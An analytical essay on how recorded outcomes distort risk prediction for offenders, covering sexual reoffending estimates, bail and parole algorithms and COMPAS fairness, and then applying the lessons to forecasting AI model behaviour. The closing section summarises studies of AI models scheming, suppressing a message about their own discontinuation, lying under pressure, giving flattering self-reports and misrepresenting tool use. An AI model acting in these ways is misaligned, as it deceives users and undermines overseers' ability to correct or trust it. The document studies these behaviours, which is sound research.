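In the MacArthur study of discharged psychiatric patients, arrest and hospital records showed violence by 4.5% of patients. Adding interviews raised the figure to 27.5%, so the records alone missed about five in six of the violent patients.

If a psychiatrist flagged exactly the 27.5% who were violent, a researcher who checked her predictions against records alone would conclude that 84% of them were false positives. Much of an expert's apparent error can therefore come from the criterion, the recorded outcome used to measure violence. Monahan's "one out of three" came from studies that relied mostly on records, so it probably understates how often the predictions came true. The experts were not necessarily more skilled than those studies suggested, however, because records also miss violence by people the experts considered safe.

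Interviews can also miss offences, because patients may hide an attack and relatives don't see everything. Interviews are still rare in research on risk tools. Of the 50 studies of discharged forensic patients that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, only three used reports from patients or people who knew them. Twenty-eight counted new convictions, and six gave no definition of reoffending.

### The dispute over sexual reoffending

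Unrecorded offences matter most for sexual crime, where few victims see their attacker convicted and the legal question may be whether a person will commit an offence, recorded or not. Kelley (2023) points out in *Do Sanctions Affect Undetected Sexual Offending?* that courts in Wisconsin must consider whether a man will commit sexual violence, including violence that is never detected. Tools such as Static-99R predict only recorded offences.

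Scurich and John (2019), in *The dark figure of sexual recidivism*, tried to estimate the true rate of sexual reoffending by simulation. Their model created 100 imaginary offenders and gave each one an average number of offences, low for most and high for a few. It then drew the offences each man committed and randomly selected which ones victims reported and which reports ended in a conviction. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of 81 combinations of assumptions.

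They used 15%, 35% and 100% for the chance that an offence is reported. The first two figures came from a review of research in five countries and from the American victim survey. They used 25%, 50% and 75% for the chance that a report leads to a conviction, without citing any study. They concluded that true reoffending was substantially higher than recorded reoffending under any realistic assumptions, and that researchers who called reoffending low were misleading people.

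Rice Lave, Prescott and Bridges (2021), in *The Problem with Assumptions*, showed that no simulation was needed. If r is the recorded rate and q is the chance of a report multiplied by the chance of a conviction, the model always gives

true rate = r / [r + q × (1 − r)].

| Chance of a report | Chance of a conviction after a report | q | True rate when 10% is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 13% |
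| 35% | 50% | 17.5% | 39% |
| 15% | 25% | 3.75% | 75% |

The answer depends almost entirely on q, whose values Scurich and John assumed. Rice Lave and colleagues argue that these values are too low for men with a record. People with no previous conviction for a sexual offence commit more than 90% of sexual offences, so average reporting rates are a poor guide to the rate for convicted men. If the man is on a public register, a victim may expect the police to believe her. The police also already have his fingerprints and perhaps his DNA. Reporting can also be much higher than 35%. In a 2012 national study, the authorities knew of 76% of the sexual abuse of children by one category of adult offender.

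The critics also object to the recorded rates that Scurich and John started from. One, 42%, included nonsexual violence, and another came from the high-risk men at Bridgewater. By contrast, in a Justice Department study of about 20,000 men released in 2005, police rearrested 7.7% for rape or sexual assault within nine years. Some of the starting rates counted arrests, so they did not need adjusting for failed prosecutions. With the middle values, a Californian arrest rate of 4.8% becomes a true rate of 22%, or 13% without that adjustment. The 13% figure favours the critics slightly because it makes no allowance for reports that never lead to an arrest.

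Two of their other objections are weaker. They say the model gives every offender the same chance of reoffending, but this is true only before the computer draws each man's average number of offences. If every man had the same average of one offence, 63% would reoffend, whereas the model gives 50%. They also object that the model leaves out the fall in risk over time. That would matter for a forecast of someone's later years, but the formula uses only the total number of offences in the period, not their dates. Scurich and John (2025), in *Relative Impact of Underreporting and Desistance*, added a yearly rate at which men stop offending and varied it from 0% to 20%, and the 25-year totals hardly changed.

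Kelley and her colleagues came closer to measuring q by studying 200 men whom Wisconsin had committed as sexually violent predators and who had given detailed sexual histories, checked by polygraph. Up to the first arrest, the authorities had detected the offences against 23% of the victims. After the men's first release, the figure was about 36%, which supports the argument that a record makes detection more likely. Across all the men released at some point after a sanction, it was 31%.

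Kelley then assumed that each reoffender had five victims. With a 31% chance of being caught for each victim, 84% of reoffenders would be caught, so a recorded five-year rate of 26% implies a true rate of 31%. This correction is much smaller than Scurich and John's, mostly because Kelley assumed more offences per reoffender. With her 31% chance of being caught, their formula raises a recorded rate of 10% to 26%, while her method raises it to 12%. Their model then implies only about 1.4 offences per reoffender.

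Neither number is known for an ordinary released prisoner like Daniel. Every man in Kelley's sample who was released had reoffended and was eventually caught, so the sample leaves out reoffenders who were never caught. Kelley doesn't apply her results to routine cases. If men like Daniel commit fewer offences each, or are caught less often, her correction is too small for him.

### Confessions under polygraph and in treatment

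Other researchers have asked offenders what they did. Bourke et al. (2014) describe 127 suspects with no known history of sexually abusing a child in person. At first 4.7% admitted such abuse, and another 52.8% disclosed it during polygraph procedures. DeLisi, Caropreso and colleagues (2016), in *The dark figure of sexual offending*, report that federal sex offenders disclosed 27,552 sex crime events, and call the hidden total "enormous". But a few very prolific men can account for much of such a total, so it can't be used to calculate the share of men who reoffend.

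The best-known work of this kind is the Butner study, named after a federal prison in North Carolina. In *The 'Butner Study' redux*, Bourke and Hernandez (2009) studied men serving sentences for child pornography who had volunteered for an intensive treatment programme. Many had denied abusing children in person, and a substantial number admitted it during the programme.

Rice Lave and colleagues point out that these admissions, though often cited as evidence of high reoffending, mostly don't show new offences after punishment. None of Bourke's 127 suspects had previously been arrested for a sexual offence, and the Butner study doesn't separate abuse before a man's first conviction from abuse after it. A man who hid his crimes for years and stopped after his arrest would add to the total of unrecorded offences without being a recidivist.

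The admissions may also be unreliable. According to *Suspect confession of child sexual abuse to investigators* (2022), most scientific analyses find no evidence that polygraph tests are valid. A test can still produce true confessions if the suspect believes in it, but the same pressure could produce false ones. Men in treatment may also think that staff will see a long list of victims as honest. These doubts affect the exact numbers more than the main finding, since it is hard to believe that more than half of Bourke's suspects invented crimes that could send them to prison. The studies are good evidence that a person with no recorded offences may still have committed some.

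### When detection depends on the record

If the police miss offences at random, predicted reoffending rates become badly wrong, but the measured accuracy of the ranking barely changes, and the effect is the same for experts and formulas. In the invented group of 100 prisoners described at the start, 10 of the 25 people in the high-risk band reoffended. If records included only half of the reoffenders in each band, the high band's rate would fall from 40% to 20%, but the AUC would fall only from 0.71 to 0.69. Both figures would fall by the same amount for an expert who had sorted the prisoners into the same bands.

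Unrecorded offences affect the comparison between clinical and actuarial prediction if the chance of being caught depends on facts that the formula scores. In Kelley's figures, men with a record appear to be caught more often, and most tools add points for past convictions. Part of a tool's success may come from predicting who will be caught rather than who will reoffend.

Uneven policing has the same effect. Suppose that two districts each have 1,000 men, and 30% of the men in each commit one offence. Police arrest 40% of the offenders in the first district and 20% in the second. A tool that rated everyone in the first district as higher risk would have an AUC of 0.59 for predicting arrest, although it would predict crime no better than guessing. If the arrest rate in the first district were four times that in the second, the AUC would be 0.66, about as good as some real tools. The same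 arithmetic applies if police stop one racial group more often than another. Few tools score a man's race or address, but his number of past arrests carries some of the same information. Critics and defenders of COMPAS both counted arrests, so their dispute over race has the same problem.

Experts also read police files, so they benefit from this bias when they rely on past arrests. The bias hurts experts who learn about violence that never reached the police. Suppose Mark's sister tells the psychiatrist that he hits her when he drinks. The psychiatrist predicts that he will do it again, he does, and his sister again does not tell the police. The psychiatrist's correct prediction then appears in the data as a false positive. Such cases are probably common, because even when police in England and Wales record domestic violence, they close more than half of the cases for lack of the victim's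 support.

The bias can't explain all of the formula's advantage, though. A formula also outperformed the clinicians in the Pittsburgh emergency department, where researchers did not rely on records alone. In the 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, the tools' advantage did not depend on how researchers measured reoffending.

### People who never get the chance to reoffend

Researchers who build a tool from the records of released prisoners have no outcomes for the prisoners whom the parole board refused to release. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. Burgess faced it in 1928, because all 3,000 men he studied had been paroled.

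Suppose that 100 prisoners have the same score, but information that emerges only at the hearing shows that 50 have a 20% risk of reoffending and 50 have a 60% risk. The board releases the lower-risk 50, and ten of them reoffend. A researcher who sees only those 50 will conclude that the score corresponds to a 20% reoffending rate. If a state then used the score to release all 100, 40 would reoffend instead of the expected 20. The tool would have looked perfectly calibrated because the researcher's data would not have shown the board's skill in identifying the lower-risk prisoners.

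Missing outcomes can also make a board look accurate when its impressions are worthless, because they hide its false positives. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the board's impressions help predict reoffending, which is what researchers are trying to find out. Court-ordered releases like Baxstrom's provide some of the missing outcomes. Researchers can also compare strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases, because the lenient ones release people whom the strict ones would have held.

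### Predictions that change the outcome

An expert's warning can also prevent the violence it predicts. In a hypothetical study, 100 patients are considered dangerous only by a psychiatrist, and another 100 are rated dangerous only by a formula. Without help, 40 in each group would become violent. The researchers don't show the formula's scores to the staff, so only the psychiatrist's patients get extra visits and a change of medication, which halves their risk. The study therefore records 20 violent patients in the psychiatrist's group and 40 in the formula's. The formula seems twice as accurate, although the two predictions were equally good.

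Once the staff start acting on the formula's scores, they may prevent some of the offences it predicted, and those predictions are then counted as errors too. The formula's measured accuracy in daily use may therefore fall.

Supervision can also make predictions look more accurate than they are. A probation officer who visits a high-risk man every week will notice more of his offences than one who sees a low-risk man twice a year. The high-risk man may also have more conditions to breach, and some studies count a breach as reoffending. His high rating therefore adds to the recorded reoffending that seems to confirm it. Interviews would reduce this error, because they can uncover violence by people whom nobody supervises closely, but they can't reveal an attack that treatment prevented. Even in Pittsburgh, staff may have done more for the patients who worried them and so prevented some of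 the violence the clinicians predicted.

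## What happens when judges and parole boards use the tools

An accurate tool reduces crime or imprisonment only if it changes what judges and parole boards decide, and they may ignore it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, therefore ask separately how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges who see its score make better decisions. They conclude, mostly from American research, that tools have so far had "at most modest" effects on bail and sentencing.

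### The gains that simulations predicted

At an American bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and simulated what would happen if it made these decisions. Their main result was that crime could fall by up to 24% with no increase in the jail population, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law let bail judges consider.

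Outcomes are missing for jailed defendants, so Kleinberg's team started with defendants whom lenient judges had released and used the model to choose which of them to jail, until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. They could then compare the model's results with that judge's.

A judge may expect a defendant to miss court and release him anyway because he is 18 or has children to look after, so the model's lead doesn't prove that judges predict badly. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) re-examined the New York data with a method that looks for decisions a judge could not have reached by combining accurate predictions with consistent aims. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan, who developed the method, estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic prediction mistakes. The other judges may also predict badly, or they may just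 have different aims.

Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, ran a similar simulation for New York State's parole board. They trained a model on 4,168 men released on parole between 2012 and 2015, then used it to rank everyone who had a hearing by predicted risk. The board had granted parole at just under 20% of hearings, and the men it refused had about the same predicted risk as those it released. Laqueur and Copus estimate that by releasing the lowest-risk men first, the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate.

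The extra releases could still have caused crime. The arrest rate is the share of released men whom police arrest, so releasing twice as many men at the same rate would produce about twice as many arrested parolees. Alternatively, the board could have released the same number of men and roughly halved the arrest rate.

The model had learned only from men the board chose to release, who might have been safer than their records indicated. Laqueur and Copus therefore tested it on 6,784 men whom the board had refused to release but who later left prison when their sentences ended. The model predicted their arrests accurately overall but slightly underestimated arrests for violence. The conclusions held even when the researchers doubled the predicted risk of the refused men. As in the bail study, however, the board could lawfully consider more than risk, including the seriousness of the original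 crime. Laqueur and Copus accept this, and say their estimate partly measures what is lost because the law allows it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, a low score led to a recommendation for a sentence without jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly alike but received different recommendations. Those just inside the low-risk range were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges clearly took the scores into account, although they followed fewer than half of the recommendations to avoid jail or prison.

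To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders who were eligible for a score with those who were not, before and after the change. Judges shifted prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring people, but they locked up as many nonviolent offenders as before. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

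Judges' treatment of young people explains much of this. Youth adds heavily to a risk score, but judges have traditionally considered the young less to blame. After the scores were introduced, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that doing so would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. A judge who rejects that trade-off because the young seem less to blame isn't making a prediction error.

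Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether prison had cancelled out the benefit of locking up high-risk people by making them more criminal, but they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The scores' weak predictive power is a more likely contributor. Even a tool the researchers built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

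Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, but they widened in the courts where judges responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders reduced their sentences overall, even though the state had designed it to permit longer sentences for high-risk men and it allowed no reductions for anyone else. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score makes leniency less risky for judges by protecting them from blame if the man reoffends.

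### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

The most encouraging results come from Pennsylvania, where the parole board introduced machine-learning forecasts in 2012. Each forecast predicted no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or an arrest for a violent one, and came with a reliability rating. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) examined prisoners having their first hearing. The board paroled 58% of those whose forecasts were ready in time and 62% of those whose forecasts were not.

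Berk then compared people paroled before and after most cases had forecasts. The odds of a nonviolent arrest under supervision, as opposed to no arrest, fell by 19%, and those of a violent arrest fell by 34%. Based on the odds Berk gives for the period just before the change, this is roughly four fewer people arrested for nonviolent crimes and one fewer for violent crimes per 100 released.

The design can't show that the forecasts caused the fall. The forecasts arrived gradually over six months, so there was no single date on which arrests should have dropped. Meanwhile, the researchers and officials were explaining to board members how to use risk information, which could have improved decisions by itself. When Berk allowed for a curved trend in arrests, the estimates stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to rule out chance. Berk had also worked on the forecasts he was evaluating.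 The board already used several older risk tools, so the study compares a better forecast with an existing system, not with unaided judgment.

### Bail judges who overrule the score

Overrides by some probation officers, and by most bail judges in one large American city, make a tool's predictions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. A locally tested tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overruled 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

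A lenient judge will release more people who go on to miss court or commit crimes, even if she predicts as well as the tool does. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge's results with the results the tool would have had releasing the same share of defendants. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

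Overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overruled the tool, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by deciding at random.

The skilled judges were no more experienced than the others and had similar political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the tool did not score. The less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had committed serious violence while on release.

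Angelova and colleagues thus provide good evidence that some people can recognise a broken leg, to use Meehl's example. But their percentages depend on estimates for people who were never released. Without the random assignment of cases, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool. The judges also usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about what a judge could learn from a longer one.

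Elections also affect how judges use these scores. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three economists found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

### A randomised trial and a review of 22 studies

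When researchers compare decisions before and after a tool is introduced, they can always mistake the effects of other changes for those of the tool. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by giving a judge the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine facts about the defendant, in randomly selected cases. The judge decided the rest without it. The score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to defendants' later behavior.

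*Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 studies, covering 1.4 million people, that compared cases with and without a tool in real use. Tool use was associated with fewer decisions to lock people up (an odds ratio of 0.63) and slightly less reoffending (0.85). If judges would lock up 50 people in 100 without a tool, the first ratio corresponds to about 39 with one. If 40 in 100 would reoffend without a tool, the second corresponds to about 36.

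These would be worthwhile gains, but neither remained statistically significant after Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies at high risk of bias. Too few studies examined race for the team to say whether the tools widen or narrow disparities. One team member had developed a risk tool, which the review left out, and another had co-written two of the reviewed studies but did not rate them.

### Tools that people ignore

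*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing risk tool, which is separate from the parole board's forecasts. The study is based on interviews with 23 judges and other court staff in the state.

In 2011 the New York legislature told the state's parole board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board adopted COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. Its decisions still seemed to depend heavily on the original crime. Laqueur and Copus cite a later review of 168 hearings that ended in refusal. Most of the prisoners had low-risk scores, and many had good records in prison, but the board refused them parole because of their original crimes.

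Even people who say they want a prediction tool may not use it. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted their clients' sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect. Some distrusted it because it lacked facts they knew about a case.

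A pilot in Michigan will soon provide a new test of whether prison staff do better. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that the state planned to begin it on 1 December in selected men's prisons. The new system uses continually updated data to help decide each prisoner's security level, which affects his freedom of movement and access to education. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately than the current system. In their announcement, they did not explain whether this figure refers to the AUC, to fewer errors, to the share of violent prisoners identified or to something else. They also did not say whether staff could override the result.

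### COMPAS and the two meanings of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years, and found that errors in the scores disadvantaged Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants had received a low score, compared with 48% of white defendants.

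The company that makes COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that the scores were fair because they were equally well calibrated for both groups, meaning that Black and white defendants with equal scores were rearrested at similar rates. Both sides' figures were correct. Police had rearrested a larger share of the Black defendants, and when base rates differ, an imperfect tool can't meet both standards of fairness.

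The table shows why, using two invented groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, "high risk" means a 60% chance of rearrest and "low risk" means a 20% chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Rearrested, of those rated high | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Rearrested, of those rated low | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Base rate of rearrest | 40% | 30% |
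| Rated high, of those not rearrested | 200/600 = 33% | 100/700 = 14% |
| Rated low, of those rearrested | 100/400 = 25% | 150/300 = 50% |

The labels are equally accurate for both groups, but someone in Group A who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to have been rated high risk. This follows from a general relationship, in which p is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value:

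share of non-reoffenders flagged = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity.

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and the same sensitivity in two groups with different base rates of reoffending, its false positive rates must differ between the groups, unless everyone it flags reoffends, in which case both rates are zero.

Suppose a court required the tool's error rates for Group B to match those for Group A. The tool would flag 225 of Group B's 300 reoffenders and about 233 of its 700 non-reoffenders. Only 49% of the people flagged in Group B would be rearrested, compared with 60% in Group A. Judges would detain people in Group B on weaker grounds and would have to interpret the same label differently for each group.

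Mathematics can't determine which kind of equality matters more. A defendant who won't reoffend has reason to care about his chance of being wrongly flagged, while a judge needs a given score to mean the same thing for every defendant. The theorem also takes as given the recorded base rates, which uneven policing can distort.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested, so predicting arrests less accurately does not necessarily make the public less safe. They also find that common statistical models widen the racial gap already present in the Broward data. That finding doesn't directly show how COMPAS works, because the company that makes it has published little about the formula.

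Laqueur and Copus, however, cite studies that compared victims' reports with arrests and attributed the racial gap in violent arrests to differences in offending, not in detection. But researchers have documented unequal policing of drug possession. A tool that predicts arrests for violence is therefore less open to the objection that arrest data reflect unequal policing than one that predicts arrests of any kind, the outcome ProPublica used in its main comparison.

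### The case against predicting

Other critics think better data and fairer formulas would not be enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues examined decisions based on machine-learning predictions about individuals, with COMPAS as one of their examples. They distinguish these from programs that apply an existing rule, such as one that calculates a person's welfare benefits. A defendant can't check a forecast of what he will do in the way a claimant can check whether a benefits program followed the rule.

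Wang and colleagues argue that predictive systems fail by their own standards of accuracy, efficiency and fairness. The recorded outcome may not be the one that matters, the people being judged may differ from those in the data, and some outcomes are hard to predict with any method. Even a correct prediction may lead to the wrong decision. If a defendant will probably miss court because he has no transport, the court could arrange a lift instead of jailing him.

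Most of these objections apply equally to a judge's own prediction. The case against predicting is stronger where the law could do without a prediction, for example by basing a sentence only on the crime already committed. Where the law requires one, as it often does at bail hearings, a judge without the tool must still make a prediction.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and the Act's preamble gives nationality, debts and type of car as examples of such data. A police force may not, for example, use an AI system to pick out future burglars from a list of residents on that basis alone.

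The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Detectives could use AI to help analyse the evidence against a robbery suspect, for example. The exemption does not generally permit predicting reoffending from verified records. Police tools that predict reoffending can still be lawful if they don't rely solely on profiling, but the Act classes them as high-risk and imposes duties such as documentation and human oversight. A VRAG score that a psychologist adds up by hand is probably outside the Act, because people wrote its rules and no AI system applies them.

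## Judging an AI system by its record or by readings of its dispositions

Before releasing an AI model, companies have to estimate how often it will deceive users, break rules or do other harm, much as a parole board has to estimate how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. They can judge the model by its behaviour in tests and by the behaviour of earlier models in use. Or they can try to read its dispositions, meaning its lasting tendencies to act in certain ways under certain conditions. They do this with interviews, questionnaires that the model answers about itself, and tools that examine its internal computations.

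### The two positions

The online essay *In Search of Lost Time* argues for judging an AI system by its record. It compares a kind person with a schemer who is pleasant only when it is useful. One conversation may not tell them apart, but the schemer's act becomes harder to keep up over years of success, envy and temptation. The essay argues that models are too complex for a simple account of their motives, and that a capable one could mislead anyone who tried to write one. It therefore proposes keeping a long, dated history of a model's work and repeatedly testing how the model behaves after each point in that history, though it concedes that "a perfect actor might keep acting".

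In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute propose inferring the tendencies underlying a model's record by changing the situation and seeing how its behaviour changes, so their method still relies on behaviour. For example, a model that rarely interferes with its own shutdown may have little tendency to preserve itself, or it may just avoid interfering with procedures that people have set up. Both kinds of model would pass a shutdown test, but they might act differently if the threat took another form.

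Applying the research on offenders to this dispute is an inference. The argument would run as follows:

1. Among people, records of conduct predict violence better than experts' impressions of character.
2. Readings of a model's dispositions are no more reliable than those impressions.
3. A model's record comes from conditions like the ones it will face.
4. The record is long enough to reveal the failures that matter.
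5. Trust in a model should therefore rest on its record.

The claim about people is broadly right, but most of the research compared ways of combining information rather than comparing records with impressions of character. The Psychopathy Checklist provides better support, since its conduct items usually predict more accurately than its personality items. Findings about psychiatrists and prisoners may not hold for software, however, so the other premises need their own evidence.

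### Models' descriptions of themselves

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared what 25 models reported about themselves with the advice they gave. They rewrote items from psychological questionnaires as statements about giving advice, and asked each model how far it agreed. They also turned the statements into 2,262 dilemmas and recorded what the model recommended. In one dilemma, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged it would have waited, but Grok 4 advised booking.

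Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness. But on dilemmas that divided human opinion, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Passing 50% means little by itself, because the rate depends on how attractive each option was. A more informative result is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait than others.

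In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied whether AI models can predict their own behavior. They ran 12 models (counting three twice, with and without extra reasoning) through nine tests of behaviors such as lying under pressure and breaking company policy. In one test, a user objects to a correct answer, and the researchers record how often the model gives up that answer in each school subject. They then compared several ways of predicting such rates.

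| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with the measured rates |
|---|---|
| Model describes itself, given only the situation | 0.04 |
| Model describes AI systems in general, given only the situation | 0.16 |
| Model sees its own past results | 0.19 |
| A different model sees the same past results | 0.28 |
| Model sees the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Same questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
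| Measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models' forecasts seem to reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave, with little knowledge of the particular model. An outsider given the same record predicted the model's behavior better than the model did. Naming the model as the subject also made the answers more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, it lowered the predicted rate by about 15 percentage points compared with a question about AI in general. Offenders who present themselves well have often turned out to be lower-risk, but a model's denial does not give the same reassurance, because on two of the tests models denied misbehaving in nearly every situation, whatever they had done.

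Asking a model about a specific task can predict its behaviour better than measuring its broad personality traits. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models four tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking. Broad traits predicted almost nothing. Models' answers about what they intended to do in a task had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behaviour, excluding a test of implicit bias, which is about the same as for people. But the models could still see their answers when they began the task. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link disappeared for most models. Interviewing a model may therefore mainly show how it will behave in the rest of that conversation.

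The best case for asking a model how harmful it is comes from Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure computer code, which made the models harmful in unrelated conversations, and then trained them on correct material to reverse the effect. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their measured harmfulness. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that asking a model can give useful information about its safety.

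After the corrective training, the trivia models' average self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two smaller models stopped describing themselves as harmful but remained fairly harmful. Self-ratings may reveal that training has gone badly wrong, but a developer who used them to confirm a repair could release a harmful model.

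### How far surroundings drive misbehaviour

A good record is less useful if behaviour depends heavily on circumstances. Järviniemi and colleagues built 11 simulated settings in which a model could act against people's wishes. In one, the model picks out important messages for a chief executive, and the researchers counted it as misconduct if the model suppressed a message that recommended discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of the settings independently and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

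Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they affected whether misconduct would serve some goal. They included a threat to replace the model and a hint that people would review its actions. The other six, such as the date and the amount of irrelevant text, were not strategic. The two sets explained about equal amounts of the variation in misconduct. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, setting up a conflict between its goals and people's, and telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of. A stated goal or a conflict increased misconduct in 92% of the cases where it made a clear difference.

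These figures compare features of the surroundings with one another, so they don't show how much misconduct is due to the surroundings and how much to the model. They also don't show how often misconduct occurs in ordinary use, because the first versions of the settings usually produced none and the researchers revised them until some appeared.

In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the model from that of its instructions. They gave five models the same five sets of instructions, including a neutral one and others that called for a Taoist or a corporate assistant. The models then judged one another's answers against a written set of values. The instructions accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%. The model's share would have been larger if the instructions had been more similar, but the result suggests that models have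 some lasting dispositions and that a record under one set of instructions may not carry over to another.

A developer could report separately how often a model breaks rules when its goal conflicts with the user's and when it doesn't, just as a forecast about a patient can depend on whether the patient stays sober.

A count of an AI system's misconduct may not explain why it happened. In a setting where the user asked for an urgent email, the newest Claude models in the study almost always sent it unless there was a conflict of goals. When they didn't send it, they had often stopped to ask the user for clarification. The record alone would have counted these cases as misconduct, but Järviniemi and colleagues thought they might be harmless caution. They accept that researchers will eventually need a theory of how models make decisions.

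### Forecasts for a new model

The VRAG's designers worked from a group of 618 men whose later conduct they knew. A developer with a new model has no such group, only earlier models that differ from it in unknown ways. Other models' behaviour was the best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's comparison, but it did not predict results on one test of whether models keep to a company's policy (the correlation was −0.09). Models differ greatly on tests of this kind. Other models are therefore least useful for prediction when the new model is unusual.

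OpenAI has tested a more direct method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same checks on its real conversations.

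Across forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misconduct are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with a simple rule that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The rule was about as accurate overall, and the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories. The simulation was more useful when rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That happened in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of them.

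Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real systems. They also warn that they haven't shown that the method would work for a model with substantially new powers. A record built from conversations is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it can now edit files or send messages unsupervised, where a mistake may do far more harm.

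The same model checked for misconduct before and after release, so any it couldn't detect was missing from both the forecast and the recorded outcome. Unrecorded offences cause the same problem in studies of released prisoners.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Developers can run a model thousands of times from the same starting point, which no parole board can do with a prisoner. They can also see what a model does in a simulated setting without releasing it.

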